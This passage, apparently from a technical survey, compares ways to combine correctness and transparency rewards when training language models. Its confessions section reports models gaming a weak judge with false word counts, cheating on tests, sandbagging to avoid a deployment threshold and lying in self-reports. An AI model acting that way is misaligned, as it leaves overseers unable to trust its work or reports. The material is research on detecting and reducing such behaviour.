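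The gate shrinks penalties as well as rewards. An agent that makes a dozen pointless searches and then answers wrongly receives no penalty for the searches. For long tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends gating only goals such as efficiency and leaving the rewards and penalties for format, safety and repeated actions ungated.

### Transparency as the condition

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead makes the reward for a correct answer conditional on the faithfulness of the citations. The model answers medical questions by searching guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, then lists claims with citations before giving its answer. A second model estimates the probability that each cited passage supports its claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the response earns the average of those probabilities as a faithfulness reward. If any claim falls short, the faithfulness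 reward is −0.5 and the response earns no reward for a correct answer. The requirement applies to each claim so that well-supported claims cannot make up for an invented one.

The faithfulness reward has a weight of 0.5. Leaving aside two smaller terms for the quality and number of searches, a correct and fully supported response scores 1.5, a wrong but fully supported one 0.5, and any response with an unsupported claim −0.25. Adding 0.25 to each score makes no difference to GRPO and gives 1.75, 0.75 and 0, which is a transparency gate with a correctness bonus of 1/0.75, or about 1.3. In the running example, the clear guesser wins only if this bonus is below 0.23.

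Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of unsupported claims, meaning those with no citation or with a cited passage that did not support them, from 16.5% to 31.8%. With the full reward, accuracy was 75.1% and 4.7% of claims were unsupported. Chen and colleagues then removed only the gate and kept the faithfulness reward as an added term. Unsupported claims rose to 12.8%, and accuracy hardly changed, at 75.0%. Without any faithfulness reward, 28.5% of claims were unsupported. The added term therefore accounted for more than half of the reduction, but a correct answer with invented support still earned enough reward under the sum for the model to keep producing some.

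The measure is narrower than faithfulness as defined earlier. It tests whether the cited text supports the claims, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish whether that text influenced the answer. *FaithRL* (2026) applies a similar condition to reasoning. It calls a correct answer reached by unfaithful reasoning a lucky guess, and its strictest setting removes the reward for such answers.

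### Requiring both at once

The product treats the two goals alike and pays only when a response meets both. An earlier method achieved something similar while still adding the rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked on RLHF, where a reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. If designers simply add two such scores, a very high score for helpfulness can make up for a poor one for harmlessness. The remedy was to transform each score r before adding:

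u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. In the standard model of such comparisons, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of two such probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements of a given response are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good in both respects.

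Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. Measured from the reference, the raw scores are 2.2 + 2.2 for the balanced response and −0.2 + 4.6 for the lopsided one, so both total 4.4. The products of the chances are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced response scores 1.8 times as high. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and harmless, and it improved more on the two together with transformed scores than with raw ones, at every strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The transform does not suit a checked answer worth exactly 0 or 1, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a problem that an explicit product avoids.

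Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tried such an all-or-nothing rule on a model that reasons about images. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and its reasoning led to that answer. This helped keep the reasoning and answers consistent. The researchers then combined the rule with training data in which 40% of the questions came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, sometimes right and sometimes misleading. They wanted the model to learn when to ignore these hints, but it learned shortcuts such as following the correct ones, which was an easy way to satisfy both conditions. A rule that rewards only joint success steers the model toward the easiest way to achieve it, which may not be where the designer wants the model to improve.

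### When the gate is too strict

When all the responses to a hard problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from a correctness gate, whereas a sum could still train it to write clearly. A transparency gate has the same weakness when transparency is rare. Suppose a model starts with the opaque solver's rates on every question and training samples eight responses at a time. The chance that none of the eight is transparent is 0.9⁸, or 43%. In that case even correct answers earn nothing, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the product, the chance that no response earns anything is 51%.

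Verma warns that a gate cannot shape behaviour when almost every response fails it. Designers can reduce this problem by teaching the model to pass the gate before they apply the gate in training. Chen and colleagues first trained their model on 38,000 examples filtered for correct answers and supported claims. Verma recommends similar preparation, partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

A large bonus causes a different problem, even when some responses pass. Suppose a group contains one correct and transparent response, one correct but opaque response and two wrong ones. Under the normalised correctness gate at λ = 1, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the correct but opaque response gets an advantage of about +0.30. At λ = 9 its score is 0.1 and its advantage is about −0.42, so training makes a correct answer less likely. In this group, the advantage becomes negative when λ exceeds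 2. The product gives the correct but opaque response the same score as the wrong ones. The average scores in the running example do not show this problem, because the clear solver has the highest average at every λ above 0.18. A model that cannot yet write like the clear solver may lose its ability to solve problems before it learns to explain its solutions.

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of strictness with length as the second goal. Their rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer no more than 10% longer than the shortest correct solution the model has found to that problem, a reduced reward for a longer correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. They varied the reduced reward while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model scored 27.9% on AIME24, the 2024 problems of the same competition, and 81.0% on MATH-500, an easier set.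 The second column of the table shows the λ at which the normalised gate would give the same reduced reward.

| Reward for a correct but long answer | Equivalent λ | AIME24 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 7.92% | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |

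When long correct answers received no reward, the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. Giving long correct answers half the full reward was enough to keep accuracy slightly above its starting level on both tests.

The experiment shows how much accuracy a model can lose when a correct answer that fails the second test earns no more than a wrong one. It does not indicate what value of λ would be safe for a transparency reward, because the second test was for length. A length limit removes working that the model may need, and clear writing may take more words. The length target also tightened whenever the model found a shorter solution, which a standard for clear writing need not do.

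## The case for minimum levels and strict priorities

With a sum or a gate, the designer decides how much transparency is worth and learns only after training how transparent the model has become. With a constraint, the designer sets the level of transparency and the training algorithm looks for the weight that produces it. If C(π) and T(π) are the average correctness and transparency of a policy π, and τ is the minimum level, the problem is

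maximise C(π) subject to T(π) ≥ τ

In the running example, a floor of 0.9 rules out the opaque solver, and the clear solver is the most accurate choice that remains. The floor is also less sensitive than a weight to changes in the available policies. If the clear solver were correct only 40% of the time, a narrower range of weights would select it, but a floor of 0.9 would still select it. The floor would allow this loss of 40 points of accuracy because it doesn't limit how much correctness the model may give up to reach the required transparency.

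The designer can also maximise transparency while requiring a minimum level of correctness. A minimum of 0.7 selects the clear solver too, but this version does not limit how much transparency can be lost.

### Dual ascent step by step

Training needs a single score, so the usual method folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ(T(π) − τ)

The multiplier λ is never negative. For any fixed λ, the term −λτ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that a sum with weight λ would choose. Dual ascent changes that weight during training by repeating two steps. It first trains the policy on correctness plus λ times transparency. It then measures the policy's average transparency T and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

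λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − T))

The multiplier λ rises while transparency is below the floor and falls while transparency is above it. Suppose the floor is 0.5, η is 0.1, λ starts at zero, and training always reaches the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Transparency | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Opaque solver | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | Opaque solver | 0.1 | 0.08 |
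| 3 | 0.08 | Opaque solver | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | Opaque solver | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | Clear solver | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.12 | Opaque solver | 0.1 | 0.16 |

From here the last two rounds repeat. Over many rounds, half the responses come from each policy, which gives an average transparency of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.75. No other mixture that meets the floor is more accurate. With smaller steps, the multiplier swings less and settles around 0.125, the weight at which the opaque solver and the clear solver get the same total reward under a sum.

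The solution is therefore a mixture of the two policies in the table, and neither is right to deploy alone. Stopping after round 5 produces the clear solver, while stopping after round 6 produces the opaque solver, which misses the floor by a wide margin. A real network changes gradually and may settle somewhere between the two, but the designer still has to check the final model, because meeting the floor on average over training doesn't guarantee that the final model meets it.

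The multiplier also measures how much accuracy is lost per unit increase in the floor. Raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by 0.1 × 0.125, or 0.0125. Above 0.9, only the clear guesser can raise the average, and the multiplier jumps to 5. Raising the floor from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore cuts accuracy from 0.7 to 0.45. If no policy can reach the floor, the multiplier keeps rising until correctness hardly affects training. A designer who monitors the multiplier can see this happening and lower the floor.

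### What an average floor allows

A transparency floor of 0.5 applies to the average over responses, so clear responses can make up for opaque ones. The even mixture meets this floor even though half its responses come from a policy that is opaque 90% of the time. A transparency gate would withhold the reward from each opaque response.

Maximising correctness under an average transparency floor favours opaque responses on the questions where opacity adds the most correct answers. Suppose half the questions are easy enough to solve in plain steps and the other half are hard enough that compressed notes raise accuracy. The model can meet a floor of 0.5 by explaining all the easy answers and none of the hard ones, although readers probably need explanations most on the hard ones. Separate floors for easy and hard questions would prevent this, but they would require another multiplier and a reliable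 way to tell the questions apart.

Constraints were first used on language models for safety, where averaging raises the same concern. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, each on its own set of human judgements. It then maximised average helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm, over three rounds of training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting score for a response as r − λ(c − d), where r is helpfulness, c is harm, d is the limit and λ is the weight on harm relative to helpfulness. In *BeaverTails* (2023), this training lowered the harm scores of the language model Alpaca-7B on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

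Later methods replaced the limit on the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. A constraint like RAD's could help with graded transparency scores by ruling out even a few very opaque responses. It would add nothing for yes-or-no scores, because their average already determines the whole distribution.

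Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses thresholds to prevent over-optimisation. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and pushing its score too high can make the answers worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find the turning point, called the proxy point. The designer trains a model to maximise the proxy, plots the proxy against a more trusted score, and notes where the trusted score stops improving. A second training run then aims for that level of the proxy while keeping the model close to its starting point. Most transparency rewards are proxies too, which is a good reason to prefer a required level to a reward that keeps growing. Once the model meets the level, the multiplier falls and the model gains less from impressing the judge further.

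### Constraints under group standardisation

GRPO complicates dual ascent because group standardisation changes the weights that the multipliers are meant to set. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Constrained GRPO. The designer defines each violation as a yes-or-no event and sets a maximum rate for it, such as 1% of attempts. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1, so a constraint that the model keeps violating can take over almost all of the training signal.

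If the algorithm adds the rewards first and standardises the total, the effective weight of component k is

λₖ × σₖ / σ(total)

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of component k within the group. The standard deviation of the total depends on every multiplier, so changing one multiplier changes the effective weight of every other component. In the group of four where one response is correct but opaque, one is wrong but clear, and the other two earn nothing, correctness and transparency both have an effective weight of 0.87 when the weight on correctness and the multiplier on transparency are 1. Tripling the multiplier raises transparency's effective weight only to 1.06 and cuts that of correctness to 0.35. The effective weight of a second constraint could also fall, even if its own multiplier stayed the same.

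Girgis and colleagues standardise each component separately and then apply the multipliers, as *GDPO* does with fixed weights. In the example, tripling the multiplier then triples the weight of transparency without changing the weight of correctness. With a fixed weight, the drawback of separate standardisation is that the designer can no longer read the exchange rate from the formula. This matters less for a constraint, because the designer has chosen a minimum level and the multiplier responds to the actual rate of violations. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not optimise the original Lagrangian exactly, so it may favour a different policy among those that meet the minimum level.

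The first comparison of the two orders used a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery no more than 1% of the time. With separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards the limit, so the agent was using the violations it was allowed. When the algorithm summed first, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The earlier example of a weight of 0.01 acting like a weight of 1 shows how this can happen. With a transparency floor, the equivalent would be a model that keeps trading correctness for transparency after it has met the floor.

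Their second test allows a comparison of constraints with a gate and a sum. A 3-billion-parameter model planned routes for a car. The benchmark's score is a gate, because it drops to zero if the car breaks any of several safety rules. In the constrained runs, they maximised progress and comfort while requiring 99% compliance with each of three rules.

| Training signal | Score on real driving scenes |
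|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 0.651 |
| The gated score itself | 0.612 |
| Sum with equal weights, standardised separately | 0.490 |
| Sum with tuned weights, standardised separately | 0.623 |
| Constraints, summed before standardising | 0.743 |
| Constraints, standardised separately | 0.774 |

Girgis and colleagues attribute the gate's poor result to the loss of all learning signal whenever the car breaks one rule. With constraints, the car stayed within the drivable area in 92.8% of test scenes, up from 78.9% before this training but short of the required 99%.

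In the third test, language models solved school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K. The goal was short answers, with correctness and two formatting requirements as constraints. The last row of the table is for PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network instead of comparing responses within a group.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Average tokens, 7B model |
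|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (*GDPO*) | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constraints, summed before standardising | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constraints, standardised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constraints with PPO | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the sum made its answers shorter but less often correct, because brevity was easier to achieve. Under GRPO, the constraint on correctness prevented much of this loss of correctness only with separate standardisation. Constraints with PPO preserved correctness about as well but produced longer answers. None of these experiments rewarded transparency, but in Faithful GRPO, Kancheti and colleagues apply constraints to the quality of written reasoning.

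### Strict priorities and slack

The designer needs some idea of what the model can achieve before setting a floor. If the most transparent policy available were transparent only 60% of the time, a floor of 90% would be impossible to meet. A lexicographic order doesn't require the designer to choose a level. It compares policies on the second goal only when they are equally good on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

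Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order by repeated filtering. Let Π₀ be the set of all policies and Jᵢ(π) the average of reward i under policy π. For each reward in order of priority, the next set is

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : (highest Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

The slack εᵢ is the loss on goal i that the designer will accept for the sake of later goals. With zero slack, each round keeps only the policies tied for best on that round's goal.

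| Order | Slack on the first goal | Policies that survive | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 0 | Opaque solver | Opaque solver |
| Transparency first | 0 | Clear guesser | Clear guesser |
| Transparency first | 0.1 | Clear solver and clear guesser | Clear solver |
| Correctness first | 0.1 | Opaque solver and clear solver | Clear solver |

Without slack, a strict order keeps the model from trading away the first goal but doesn't limit how much of the second it gives up. Putting correctness first gives up 80 points of transparency to keep 10 points of accuracy, and would give up as much to keep a hundredth of a point. Putting transparency first gives up 50 points of accuracy to gain 10 points of transparency. With slack, the designer knows in advance the most that the first goal can lose, whatever policies turn out to be available, which is a stronger assurance than a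 weight can give.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain the difference between slack and a threshold. Slack lets the journey take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible time, while a threshold requires it to take at most 30 minutes. In the running example, a slack of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9 on transparency set the same minimum only because the best policy reaches 1.0. They also show that a ranked list of thresholds reduces to a series of constrained problems. The designer checks whether the model can meet the first threshold, then the first two together, and continues until the next one can't be met alongside the earlier ones.

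Skalse and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm. The first estimates how much of each reward will follow from each available action. It keeps the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on the first reward, filters those by the second reward, and picks at random from what remains. They proved that this finds a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' values. That difference generally can't be known beforehand. For a language model, every possible next token is an action, so the method would also need separate estimates of correctness and transparency for each token.

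Their second algorithm is closer to how developers train language models. It trains the policy on the first reward, records the level it reaches, and then maximises the second reward while a multiplier holds the first near that level. Skalse and colleagues run these stages simultaneously, with slower learning rates for the lower priorities. The algorithm is dual ascent with a minimum level that is found during training instead of set in advance, and each update still follows a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as training proceeds.

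They tested both kinds with safety as the first priority. In a grid world with unsafe squares, an algorithm of the first kind was the safest but never earned the reward for reaching the goal, just as the clear guesser is perfectly transparent but solves little. Algorithms of the second kind were about as safe as most of the others and earned the most reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver. The lexicographic ones still learned to reach their destination more often, because they moved on to the second goal when they made no progress on the first. A multiplier on an unreachable floor would instead have kept rising until the second goal had almost no effect.

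Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that methods of this kind need thresholds tuned to the scale of each reward. Their algorithm instead adjusts the direction of each parameter update. If g₁ and g₂ are the directions that most improve the first and second goals, the algorithm takes the direction d closest to g₂ for which g₁ · d is not negative. This removes the part of the second goal's update that would, to a first approximation, harm the first. They tested the algorithm on two-dimensional navigation, and researchers have since tried a related projection on a language model.

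### Why a single reward cannot express a strict order

When correctness and transparency vary continuously, no real-valued score can reproduce a lexicographic order, so even a very large weight on the first goal cannot give the same result as strict priority. Suppose such a score U(c, t) existed, with correctness c ranked ahead of transparency t. For every level of c, full transparency would have to score higher than none, leaving a gap between U(c, 0) and U(c, 1). The gaps for different levels of c could not overlap, because any increase in c outranks any change in t. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number. But there are uncountably many levels of c and only countably many rational numbers, so the score cannot exist.

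Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the problem to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some random mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. With transparency first, the clear guesser ranks above the clear solver, which ranks above the opaque solver. A mixture of eight parts clear guesser to one part opaque solver matches the clear solver's transparency of 0.9 but is correct only 27% of the time, so it ranks below the clear solver. Any larger share of the clear guesser makes the mixture rank above the clear solver, so no mixture ties. Hausner showed that, without this axiom, preferences can be represented by a list of utilities compared in lexicographic order. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that an ordinary reward function cannot express a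 lexicographic objective either, except in degenerate cases, such as when only the first reward matters.

Single responses are easier to rank because correctness and transparency take only a few values. The reward 2C + T puts them in strict order of correctness:

| Response | 2C + T |
|---|---|
| Correct and transparent | 3 |
| Correct but opaque | 2 |
| Wrong but transparent | 1 |
| Wrong and opaque | 0 |

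Training maximises the average reward, and the average of 2C + T is an ordinary weighted sum, equivalent to w = 0.5. Training on this reward therefore does not put correctness strictly first. The opaque solver scores 1.7, the clear solver 2.3 and the clear guesser 1.4, so the reward selects the clear solver, whereas a strict priority on correctness selects the opaque solver.

Adding a transparency reward to a task reward can lower accuracy even if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, because training maximizes the average reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a clear method earns 1. On one question, the model can use an opaque method that works 60% of the time or a clear one that works 40% of the time. The opaque method averages 1.2 points and the clear one 1.8, so training favors the clear method and accuracy on that question is 20 percentage points lower.

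A larger weight on correctness can fix this for a known set of policies, but no weight is large enough for every set. In the running example, the reward MC + T selects the opaque solver when M exceeds 8. If the example also included a policy that was correct 79% of the time and always transparent, M would have to exceed 90.

### Rankings tried on language models

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, put honesty or harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and uses no reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each on both goals, and writes an improved answer. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both goals and the scores don't vary too much. It then prefers the answer in each pair that scores higher on the first goal, and uses helpfulness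 to break ties.

On questions that test honesty, the ratings another model gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 6.30 to 7.75 for honesty and slightly, from 7.75 to 7.83, for helpfulness. When Huang and colleagues gave harmlessness priority and compared the method with rewarded soups, the method was rated 9.90 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness. The best soup had the same harmlessness rating but only 6.17 for helpfulness. On unfamiliar prompts from a second collection of risky requests, the priority raised harmlessness from 8.22 to 9.29 but lowered helpfulness from 6.11 to 5.26.

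These results are weak evidence about strict priority, because part of the method works like a sum. Training gives each pair of answers a weight that grows with the difference between their total scores. If one answer is two points more honest and two points less helpful than the other, the totals are equal and the pair gets a weight of zero. The model therefore learns least from pairs in which the two goals conflict most evenly, where a strict priority would matter. The honesty rating also covers only the answer, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether any written reasoning was faithful.

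*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a lexicographic order into GRPO, but transparency is not one of the ranked criteria. The method sorts each group of responses by correctness, then by length in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and then by a reward model's preference. In one version, the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for rank. This has the same limitation as 2C + T, since training still maximises an average even though the ranking within each group is strict.

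A correct answer with a low rank can get a negative advantage, as it can under a strict gate. Niu and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the advantage of a correct response at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong response at or below +0.001. On an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in mathematics was 65.9%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary GRPO, and average response length fell from 6,567 tokens to 5,025. In a separate test on a smaller model, leaving out the length ranking changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. A transparency score could replace length in this scheme, though it might reduce accuracy more.

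Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, came closer to ranking transparency. They ranked correctness first, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. A judge model scored reasoning quality by averaging four ratings, one for clarity and the others for valid steps, checking and efficiency.

They first trained specialist models for the different goals. A student model then wrote its own responses, and the method identified the first goal on which each response fell short. If the answer was wrong, or the reasoning was worse than average for that question, a reasoning specialist corrected the response token by token. If the response passed both of those tests but fell short on conciseness, the conciseness specialist corrected it. A response that passed all three tests was not corrected. A projection similar to the one in *LPPG-RL* removed any part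 of a correction that opposed a higher-priority specialist.

The student had about 30 billion parameters, and the test questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Correct | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Sum with equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| Sum with 25 times the weight on correctness | 70.0% | 0.717 | 0.810 |
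| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Strict priority | 74.5% | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 74.4% | 0.770 | 0.796 |

Strict priority gave the best results on the first two goals and avoided the collapse that came with equal weights. But its results hardly differed from those of the reasoning specialist alone, and the student gained only 0.002 in conciseness over that specialist. The comparison also somewhat favours strict priority, because the student learned from specialists that had each already had 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

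When Jang and colleagues split the goals into five ranks with four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the specialists' improvement in correctness and in the validity of its reasoning steps. Checking and efficiency, ranked third and fourth, ended slightly below their starting levels. Clarity had no rank of its own because the specialist they trained for it did not become meaningfully clearer than the starting model. Jang and colleagues warn that strict routing can leave later goals with too little training, because a specialist receives only responses that have passed every earlier test. This could happen to a transparency goal ranked below several others.

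## The case for keeping the two rewards apart

Sums, gates, constraints and rankings all determine, explicitly or implicitly, how much of one goal a model may give up for the other. A designer can avoid setting this trade-off by never rewarding the same text for both goals. The model can answer first and then write a report that is rewarded only for honesty, or a second model can explain what the first has solved. The designer can also reward only correct answers and use measures of the reasoning just to monitor the model. REMUL, the method of Sivakumaran and colleagues, partly separates the two goals by training one model on them with separate losses.

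### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a separate confession after its answer. A system message, which comes from the developer rather than the user, asks for the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

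Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Confession training instead applies the answer's reward only to the answer's tokens and the confession's reward only to the confession's tokens. A model that cheats on a test and then admits it keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in without losing what it gained. The separation also avoids rewarding the model for attempting less. Simple answers are probably easier to report on accurately, so if the confession's reward also applied to the answer's tokens, the model could earn more of it by giving simpler answers.

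The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues expect models to confess honestly anyway, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it earns more reward on average by cheating. When it has to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. Honesty then earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the judge only has to check one fault that the model has pointed out, whereas exposing a false denial may mean searching the whole answer.

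OpenAI tested the method by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to confess, then giving it tasks unlike the training data that were designed to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions and invented facts. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have left 22% of those violations unconfessed. The confessions also remained effective when the model answered without any chain of thought, so the method might still be useful if written reasoning became unreadable.

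The most informative experiment used the same deliberately weak judge for both the task reward and the confession reward. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which led the judge to accept them. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers, but the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model annotated its sentences with false counts and then reported that it had not met the word limits. The argument about least resistance predicts this result, at least for a fault that is easy to check once someone points it out.

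Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The judge can grade a confession without a reference answer, so developers could add confessions to all their training tasks instead of using a special set of honesty tests.

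### Objections to confessions

A model trained this way has no new reason to behave well. In the running example, the answer's reward still favours the opaque solver, which now adds an honest report to its opaque reasoning. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to monitor and diagnose bad behaviour, not to prevent it. Developers could use the reports to find and fix the tests the model has learned to cheat. But if they lowered the answer's reward whenever the model confessed, they would give it a reason to stop confessing.

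Many failures to confess are honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all of these failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its error. This suggests that the model was rarely trying to hide anything, but the reader still gets a flawed answer and a report that doesn't mention the flaw. A model that cannot count its own words cannot reliably confess to a miscount, and rewarding honesty alone will not teach it to count.

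It is also unclear whether the results apply to deliberate deception. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, and OpenAI's researchers found no intentional omissions when they examined its mistaken confessions from that stage. If the model was not lying before, the gains may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. A stronger test would start with a model that lies when asked about its conduct, then check whether confession training stops the lying.

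OpenAI's researchers agree that they did not choose the tests to provoke dishonest confessions and that blatant lies were rare. They point to the experiment with the weak judge, in which the model learned to mislead the judge without anyone training it to, yet still became more candid in its reports. This answers part of the objection, but they did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward. So nobody knows whether, without that reward, candour would have declined, stayed level or improved as the model became familiar with its way of misleading the judge.

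Other attempts to train self-reports have had mixed results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, that taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. After this training, the models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Researchers at Anthropic tried to train a channel reserved for honest statements. In their tests, models used the channel to repeat lies they had learned to tell elsewhere, and it worked no better than general honesty training.

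The argument about least resistance also weakens as cheating becomes harder to detect. Suppose a judge misses a subtle form of tampering 99% of the time and misunderstands an honest account of it 5% of the time. A false denial then succeeds in 99% of cases and an honest confession in 95%, so the model gets more reward by lying. OpenAI's researchers are exploring giving the judge more computing power than the model and increasing the penalty for leaving out any tampering. Both changes would lower the expected reward for a denial, but the penalty only matters if the judge detects some of the omissions.

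Motives are even harder to check than actions. In one test, the model learned that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid the threshold. They also acknowledge that a confession may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought might reveal. A monitor given the confession instead of the chain of thought was often worse at detecting what had influenced an answer, although those tests mostly concerned hints and biases, not wrongdoing.

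Finally, even separate rewards can train the same parameters, so training a model to confess can change how it answers, for better or worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the model answers normally. Barak and colleagues see a benefit in shared parameters, because the confessing model can draw on the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet measured how much this improves the confessions.

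### A solver and a translator

To make the explanation itself checkable, rather than a report on it, a designer can divide the work between two models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver on correctness alone. They then freeze the solver and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller model, the verifier, can check. Kirchner and colleagues had trained one model both to find the answer and to make it checkable. Because Kim and Lee's solver is frozen, the translator cannot lower its accuracy by simplifying its method, and the translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer.

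The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must write a convincing case for a different one. The verifier learns to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of text. Its training includes examples from earlier rounds so that old tricks do not start working again.

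The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the training algorithm standardises their verifier scores within the group. If v is the standardised score, the reward in the faithful role is as follows.

| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its answer differs from the solver's | −2 |
| Same answer, v zero or negative | −2 |
| Same answer, v positive, solver correct | v |
| Same answer, v positive, solver wrong | −v |

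In the last row, the translator loses reward for making a very convincing case for a wrong answer, but the penalty is too small to remove the incentive to persuade. Among four versions, v cannot exceed about 1.73, so a translation that scores above average always earns more than the −2 given to one that scores below average. When the solver is wrong, the translator therefore earns the most for a version that is only slightly more convincing than average, and the least for one that the verifier scores below average.

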